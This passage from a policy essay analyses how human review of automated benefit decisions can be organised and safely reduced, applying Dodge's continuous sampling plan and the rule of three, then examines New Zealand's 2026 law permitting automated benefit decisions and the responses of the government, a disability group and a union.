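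Adverse decisions should go to a specialist unit, which can learn the benefit rules thoroughly and obtain access to other agencies' records. The unit also sees cases from every office, so it can notice when 20 people have lost benefit for the same bad reason. It needs the power to stop the system from issuing more of those decisions while someone investigates. The service has to grant this power explicitly, because the EDPS lists as a common wrong assumption that people overseeing a system have the authority to decide and the means to override it. The unit doesn't know the jobseeker, so it should phone her before it confirms a cut. It also has to receive the caseworker's notes automatically, which didn't happen in Sweden.

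Requests for a human review can also go to someone in the specialist unit who hasn't handled the case before. An appeals officer should take the case only if the jobseeker still disagrees. At Nevada's average of three hours to write a ruling, even the 100 requests in the example would take an appeals officer 300 hours a month instead of 75. Appeals officers are too expensive for routine checks, and if they confirmed decisions in advance, they couldn't judge them independently on appeal.

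For high-stakes decisions, DLA Piper suggests that organisations may need a second reviewer, escalation to senior management or a tie-breaker. The German instruction kept the agency's existing rules on which payments needed one employee's approval and which needed two, even when software had prepared the case. In the invented example, a second specialist for all 500 adverse decisions would take another 250 hours. If each reviewer independently catches 80% of the errors, together they catch 96%, or about 38 of the 40 instead of 32. Each extra error caught would take about 39 hours. That is probably too much for a short suspension, where the service can repay the money, but reasonable for a finding of fraud.

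The two reviewers will be less independent if they read the same incomplete file, or if the second can see that the first has approved the output. The second reviewer should record her own decision before seeing the first reviewer's. If they disagree, a third specialist is a better tie-breaker than a senior manager, who may be responsible for meeting the savings target.

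## Reducing review after a good record: a worked sampling rule

In the invented example, the escalation queue and its random check take 802 hours of staff time a month. If reviewers find few errors for a year, managers will want to spend fewer hours. Since 1943, factories have had a rule for reducing checks after a good record. Its arithmetic is simple enough for an employment service to calculate in advance how many wrong decisions the rule would let through.

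### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), a Bell Labs paper, describes the rule, which H. F. Dodge designed for goods that come off a production line one after another. The inspector first checks every item until she has found $i$ good ones in a row. She then checks only a random fraction $f$ of the items. When she finds a defective one, she goes back to checking every item until she again has $i$ good ones in a row. The plan later became a US military standard, which was last revised in 1988, according to SQC Online's *Military Standard 1235C*.

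The average share of items she checks depends on the error rate, $p$. (Both $p$ and $f$ had other meanings in earlier formulas.) Suppose for now that she notices every error in the items she checks. Each attempt at a clean run succeeds with probability $(1-p)^i$, so on average she meets $\frac{1-(1-p)^i}{(1-p)^i}$ errors before one succeeds. She meets one error in every $1/p$ items, so checking everything lasts for an average of $u$ items. Sampling then lasts for an average of $v$ items, because each item has a chance of $fp$ of being both wrong and checked:

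$$u = \frac{1-(1-p)^i}{p(1-p)^i}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{fp}.$$

She checks all of the first $u$ items and a fraction $f$ of the next $v$, which gives the average share checked:

$$F = \frac{u+fv}{u+v} = \frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-p)^i}.$$

The international standard ISO 2859 has comparable switching rules for goods that arrive in batches. Inspectors tighten their checks after rejecting two batches out of five, and return to normal after accepting five in a row. They may reduce their checks below normal only after a run of good batches, and only if production is steady and the responsible authority agrees.

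### The plan applied to benefit decisions

Suppose an AI system prepares benefit decisions, and the service applies Dodge's plan with $i = 150$ and $f = 10\%$. If 1% of the outputs are wrong, reviewers must check an average of 352 cases to get 150 correct ones in a row. They then check only 10% of cases, and find the next error after an average of 1,000 decisions, of which they have checked 100. Overall, they check about 33% of cases, and 0.67% of all decisions are issued with an error.

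If 3% of the outputs are wrong, it takes an average of 3,181 cases to get a clean run, and sampling then lasts for an average of only 333 cases. Reviewers check about 91% of cases, and 0.26% of all decisions go out wrong. That is fewer than with the better system, because reviewers look at nearly everything. As long as the error rate is steady, the long-run average share of decisions that go out wrong can't exceed 0.73%, which it reaches when about 1.4% of the outputs are wrong.

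Checking 20% of cases after 98 clean ones gives the same ceiling of about 0.73%, but at an error rate of 1% reviewers would check 40% of cases instead of 33%. *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan* (Shankar and Mohapatra, 1994) has tables for finding the sampling rate and number of clean cases that meet a chosen ceiling with the least inspection, if the error rate is known.

The formula assumes that every case has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Machine parts may come close to meeting this assumption, but benefit errors often come in clusters, for example when a rule is faulty. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, worked out ceilings for several modified plans without this assumption. A service whose errors cluster should look at those versions before promising a figure like 0.73%.

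When a reviewer finds an error during sampling, an average of nine other wrong decisions have already gone out since sampling began. Besides returning to full review, the benefit office should check the unreviewed decisions from that period for the same fault, a duty that a factory may not have.

### Why passive reviewers break the rule

So far the reviewers have caught every error. If they catch only a share $c$, they find errors at the rate $cp$, and the formulas become

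$$F = \frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-cp)^i}, \qquad \text{share left wrong} = p(1-cF).$$

| Wrong outputs | Catch rate | Share of cases checked | Decisions that leave with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 33% | 0.67% |
| 3% | 100% | 91% | 0.26% |
| 3% | 60% | 63% | 1.9% |
| 3% | 20% | 22% | 2.9% |
| 3% | 0% | 10% | 3.0% |

If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, about seven times as many wrong decisions get out as with perfect reviewers. Some get out because reviewers miss the error. Each missed error also counts as a clean case, so the service completes a clean run and reduces checking sooner. There is also no longer a ceiling on the share of wrong decisions that get out. If 10% of outputs were wrong, reviewers would check practically every case, and 4% of decisions would still be wrong when issued.

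Requiring a longer run of clean cases only partly helps. With a run of 250 instead of 150, the share of cases checked goes back up to 91%, but about 1.4% of decisions still go out with an error because reviewers miss 40% of the errors in the cases they check.

The error rate $p$ and the catch rate $c$ affect the rule only through their product, so a system with 3% errors and a 20% catch rate gets as much checking as one with 1% errors and a 60% catch rate. If a reviewer approves everything, her record is perfect, and the service moves to sampling after her first 150 cases and never goes back. In Poland, caseworkers changed 0.58% of profiles in the first half-year. The rule would have cut checking there to about 21% of profiles, even though many of those caseworkers left apparent mistakes uncorrected.

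The catch rate may also fall as reviewers get used to a system that is usually right. If it fell from 60% to 30% while the system's error rate stayed at 3%, the share checked would drop from 63% to 30%. Managers would probably mistake this for an improvement in the system.

Dodge's plan may even encourage this. A reviewer who reports an error during sampling sends the service back to at least 150 full checks, which at 30 minutes each would take her and her colleagues at least 75 hours, so she might well accept a doubtful case. A service could reduce this pressure by giving the extra checks to another team and having someone else judge whether a correction counts as an error.

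### What 300 clean cases can establish

A manager may propose reducing review because reviewers found no errors in the last 300 cases. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of 300 cases without an error would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The service can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%.

Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. After $n$ cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a complication, for use with more than 30 cases, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

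The limit also needs correcting for the catch rate. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, 300 clean cases are worth only 180, and

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{cn} = \frac{3}{0.6 \times 300} \approx 1.7\%.$$

To lower the limit to 1%, the service would need 500 clean cases. The catch rate is also an estimate. If reviewers found 30 of 50 errors in a test, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 46% and 72%. At 46%, the limit after 300 clean cases would be about 2.2%.

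The service must also choose the 300 cases in advance. If it keeps checking until it gets 300 clean ones in a row, it will eventually get them even from a bad system. With 2% errors, this would take an average of about 21,400 cases, which a large service could get through in a few months. The same applies to the 150 clean cases in Dodge's plan. They are a signal to change the amount of checking and shouldn't be quoted afterwards as evidence of a low error rate.

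An upper limit is pessimistic, so comparing it with an average can mislead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons using the rule of three can mix methods, and that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose caseworkers without AI get 0.8% of decisions wrong, and a new system has 300 clean cases. Its upper limit of 1% doesn't mean that the system is worse, because 300 cases are too few to tell.

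### A good average can hide a bad group

In another invented example, a system makes 10,000 benefit decisions a month and 60 are wrong, an error rate of 0.6%. Only 200 of the decisions concern seasonal workers with irregular earnings, but those 200 include 40 of the 60 errors. One in five seasonal workers gets a wrong decision, compared with about one in 500 other people.

A random sample of 300 would contain about six seasonal workers. Even reviewers who catch every error would have a 16% chance of finding none in the sample. The service could then correctly claim that its overall error rate is probably below 1%. But it would know almost nothing about the error rate for seasonal workers, because six error-free cases are compatible with a rate as high as 39%.

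Dodge's plan has the same weakness if the service runs a single plan for everyone. At an error rate of 0.6%, reviewers check about 21% of cases. They would find about nine of the 40 errors among seasonal workers, leaving 31 people with a wrong decision every month. If seasonal workers had their own plan, reviewers would almost never get 150 clean cases in a row, so they would check all 200. That adds about 157 checks a month, or 78 hours at 30 minutes each.

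The service can't run a separate plan for every combination of circumstances. It could start with groups for whom the system has little data, groups that discrimination law protects, and any group with an unusual number of complaints. For a very small group, keeping full review is simplest. If the system decides ten cases a month for people with foreign pensions, reviewers would need at least 15 months to collect 150 clean cases, while checking all ten takes five hours a month.

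### What counts as a record

A low override rate can't justify reducing review, because passive reviewers also produce one. A service needs evidence that doesn't depend on reviewers noticing errors. Three kinds are practical, although each can mislead in a different way.

**Blind re-decisions**, in which a caseworker decides a case again without seeing the system's result, estimate the system's error rate. A third person should look into any case where the two results differ, because not every difference is the system's error. If two caseworkers disagree on 5% of ordinary cases, a sample of 300 will produce about 15 disagreements even when the system performs as well as they do. The main weakness is that the file may be incomplete, as it was with the unlawful Swedish sanctions. For a share of the sample, the second decision-maker should therefore phone the jobseeker or ask other agencies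 for their data.

**Planted test cases** measure the catch rate. The service adds invented cases containing known errors to the reviewer's list and counts how many of the errors she finds. One case could use a CV like Irena's, with an unfinished course. Planted cases contain only the kinds of error somebody thought of, and reviewers may recognise them if the names or documents look artificial. If reviewers find planted errors more easily than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high. The service also has to make sure no planted case leads to a real payment or letter, and it should tell staff that it uses such cases, even if it doesn't say when.

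Appeal outcomes can reveal facts missing from the files, because the person affected supplies them, but they are poor evidence that a system is accurate. Suppose a service cuts 1,000 people's benefits and 100 of the cuts are wrong. If ten of those 100 people appeal and nine win, successful appeals amount to only 0.9% of the cuts, although the true error rate is 10%. Appeals also arrive late, and very few arrive when the service doesn't notify people properly, as in Michigan. A rise in successful appeals is therefore a good reason to check more, but a low number doesn't justify checking less.

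The first two kinds work best together. Blind re-decisions show whether the system is accurate enough to need less checking, and planted cases show whether the remaining checks will detect a later decline. Before reducing review, a service should have a low error rate in blind re-decisions and a reasonably high catch rate for planted cases, for each important group.

### What resets the record, and who may reduce review

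A record is evidence only about the system that produced it, under the conditions in which it worked. All decisions should therefore return to full review when the model is updated, even if the vendor calls the update minor. The same applies when there is a change to the model's instructions or to a form or data source it depends on.

A change in the law resets the record for every decision it affects. In Australia, an earlier record of correct cancellations would not have shown that cancellations were still correct after April 2022, when Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the cancellation rule. Reviewers need new guidance before they start counting again, because if they apply the old law, they will record unlawful decisions as correct.

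A labour-market shock changes whose cases the system handles. A model with a good record on ordinary job losses may do badly when a pandemic closes restaurants and thousands of self-employed people apply for the first time. Full review may be impossible in such a period. In Nevada, for example, weekly claims grew tenfold in 2020. The service could make provisional payments with only a sample checked, and use its reviewers for refusals and cuts.

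Dodge's plan would eventually react to all of these changes without a formal reset, but people would be harmed in the meantime. During sampling, the average number of errors up to and including the first one that a reviewer finds is

$$\frac{1}{fc},$$

whatever the error rate. With 10% of cases checked and a catch rate of 60%, that is about 17. With a catch rate of 20% it is 50. A service that knows the law has changed has no reason to wait for 17 people to get a wrong decision.

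The official who is legally responsible for adverse decisions can authorise a reduction in review, using evidence from the specialist unit that checks those decisions. The manager whose budget benefits from the reduction shouldn't authorise it, and the vendor certainly shouldn't. The permission should name the decisions it covers, give the measured error and catch rates, and expire after a set period, perhaps a year. Restoring full review should be easier than reducing it. Any senior reviewer should be able to restore it at once, and managers can contest the decision afterwards.

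Some adverse decisions should stay under full review whatever their record. If a check takes 30 minutes, reviewers catch 60% of errors and 1% of decisions are wrong, checking every case is worthwhile if the service considers a wrong decision at least as bad as losing 83 hours of staff time. A wrong finding of fraud surely meets that test, as does wrongly cancelling someone's only income. If the service considers a wrongful short suspension as bad as losing 20 hours, full review stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 4%. Sampling may then be acceptable if the service can restore the money within a day or two.

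The calculation leaves out one reason for full review. When a decision depends on someone's intentions or on whether their excuse was reasonable, they should have a person to explain themselves to, even if the system's decisions are good on average.

### New Zealand: permission by statute

New Zealand has widened automated benefit decisions by changing the law, without first requiring a measured record. The Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026 passed its third reading on 29 May 2026. As 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports, the government took it through Parliament under urgency, so no select committee examined it and the public couldn't make submissions. The law applies to the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits and helps jobseekers find work through Work and Income.

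The ministry previously needed specific permission for automated decisions. In 2023 it approved a standard for them and a single use, charging child support as income, according to New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2023). The new law, New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, lets the ministry approve an automated system to make any decision or exercise any power under the legislation it administers and under assistance programmes with no basis in legislation.

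The Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement for the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) defines an automated decision as one without substantial human involvement. The ministry reported in it that no published inquiry, review or evaluation had informed the policy or was relevant to it. The ministry may have internal evidence that its existing automation works well, but Parliament had no published record to judge it by.

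### Who sees a case in New Zealand

The main use is in mandatory reviews, in which the ministry confirms at least once every 52 weeks that a person still qualifies for certain benefits and gets the right amount.

| What happens in the review | What follows |
|---|---|
| The claimant confirms that nothing has changed | Software continues the payment |
| The claimant reports a change | A member of staff reviews the information |
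| Income, housing costs or disability costs haven't changed for three years | Staff must first consider asking for more information |
| Someone who receives only supplementary help declares no income | Staff must first consider asking for more information |
| The claimant doesn't reply by the deadline | Software suspends the payment |
| The claimant still hasn't replied eight weeks later | The ministry must cancel the benefit, or after two years for some pensions |

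The two rules that send unchanged cases to staff target possible overpayments. Someone who is about to lose a payment because she hasn't replied gets no such check. Routing by stakes would reverse this, with staff reviewing suspensions first.

The ministry has a reasonable defence. The law requires it to suspend payment when a claimant misses the deadline, so staff couldn't decide otherwise. (The Australian cancellations were different, because the law there had given officers a choice.) The ministry must also give notice, normally at least 20 working days before the deadline, and can extend the time if the claimant contacts it with a good reason.

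But a person could still find out whether the notice reached the claimant, whether an exception applies, or whether her reply is sitting in unopened post. The last is a realistic possibility. According to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026), the ministry confirmed that it had wrongly suspended some people's payments because staff couldn't keep up with paperwork from a related law on mandatory reviews, in force since March 2026. In a separate failure, thousands of pensioners and veterans missed a winter heating payment because it wasn't on the list of payments exempt from suspension, so a review of something else could stop it.

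Both failures followed a change in the law, and a service should return to full review after such a change. Anyone who examined a few of the stopped heating payments could have seen that the exemption was missing.

Automated suspensions already apply to two benefits for people who care for other people's children. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (1 July 2026) lists the uses of automation the ministry has approved in reviews of these benefits, including suspension when someone does not reply. Similar rules on medical evidence start on 30 November 2026 for jobseekers with a health condition or disability, some of whom will find it hard to get a certificate in time. Those with a good reason can have up to 40 more working days if they ask before their current certificate runs out.

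### The safeguards

The law requires the ministry to have a standard for automated decisions and to consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission on it. The standard must cover seven topics, including accuracy, bias, transparency and human oversight, but the law doesn't specify what the standard must require on any of them.

New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) contains the current version, dated 7 May 2026. It has several good provisions:

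- The ministry must assess accuracy and bias before it introduces an automated decision.
- If it can't sufficiently reduce bias, it must bring people back into the process.
- It must agree beforehand how it will carry out regular monitoring and who will do the work.
- People must handle any challenge. They can correct the decision and look beyond the part that the software decided.
- A compliance review must take place at least every three years.

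Under Dodge's plan, an inspector starts by checking everything and checks less after a good record, whereas the ministry can start with no human check of individual decisions and add one if monitoring finds a problem. Instead of adding a check, the ministry can also correct the fault as soon as practicable. In that case the "Business Owner", the person accountable for the process, accepts the risk in the meantime, though claimants bear most of it.

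The standard sets no maximum error rate, minimum sample or list of events that restart testing, but it does not prevent the ministry from including these in its monitoring plans. If the ministry contacted 300 randomly chosen people whose payments had been suspended by software, and spent half an hour on each, the work would take 150 hours. If staff found no errors, the ministry could say with 95% confidence that the error rate was at most about 1%, or 1.7% if staff would notice only 60% of errors.

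### The government's case

In the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the social development minister, Louise Upston, says that the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them straightforward, and that automating those would free case managers to help people find work. It would also reduce errors and avoidable debt. The government stresses that the automation isn't generative AI. In *Modernising our processes* (2026), Work and Income promises to tell people when software has made a decision about them.

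The best evidence for this argument is the Ministry of Social Development's estimate, in *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system*, that granting the winter heating payment by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. More than 900,000 people receive the payment, so that is roughly 13 minutes per person. Spending that much time would be hard to justify when nearly everyone on the list is entitled to the payment. The argument doesn't extend to suspensions, which are presumably fewer and do much more harm when they are wrong.

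The minister also says the ministry will use automation for decisions that "do not require discretion", but neither the law nor the standard contains that limit. The standard allows the ministry to automate discretionary decisions once the Business Owner has dealt with the legal risk or accepted it, and the impact statement acknowledges that some existing automated processes include such decisions. The standard's definition of automation also includes patterns found by a machine-learning model. The current uses may all be simple rules, but the ministry could move to a learned model without going back to Parliament.

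CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) similarly argues that "straightforward" has no fixed meaning and that the ministry itself decides what counts. It adds that the ministry can change the standard whenever it likes. That is slightly overstated, since the ministry must first consult the two watchdogs, although it doesn't need their agreement. In January 2025 the Privacy Commissioner (2025) recommended reviewing the standard before expanding automation. The ministry updated it before the bill passed, but according to the disclosure statement, the commissioner's office was still concerned about such a general power.

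A narrower alternative was to keep sanctions and the expiry of benefits out of automated decisions, as Green MP Ricardo Menéndez March had proposed in an amendment to an earlier bill, the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security Amendment Bill*. This would have left the heating payment automated while a person still decided penalties.

### The union's objection

The Public Service Association, New Zealand's largest trade union, accepts that AI can make public servants more productive. Its *Maxim Institute report should be wake up call for Govt* endorses a think tank's recommendation that AI should support, not replace, human judgement in decisions affecting people's rights. The union accuses the government of ignoring that principle while cutting 8,700 public service jobs.

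The Public Service Association's later statement, *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), is more specific. It warns that after the job cuts the ministry no longer has the resources to do its work properly and monitor more automation. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, and the wrongful suspensions don't entirely support its case, because staff fell behind with the paperwork and the government could answer that more automation would have cleared it sooner.

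That answer works only for the part of the job that software can do. If software suspends payments on time but people's replies wait for staff to open them, faster automation produces more wrongful suspensions. The ministry also needs the staff freed by automation to do monitoring, phone people who haven't replied, and hear challenges. If it counts their posts as savings, nobody will have time to do the monitoring its standard requires.
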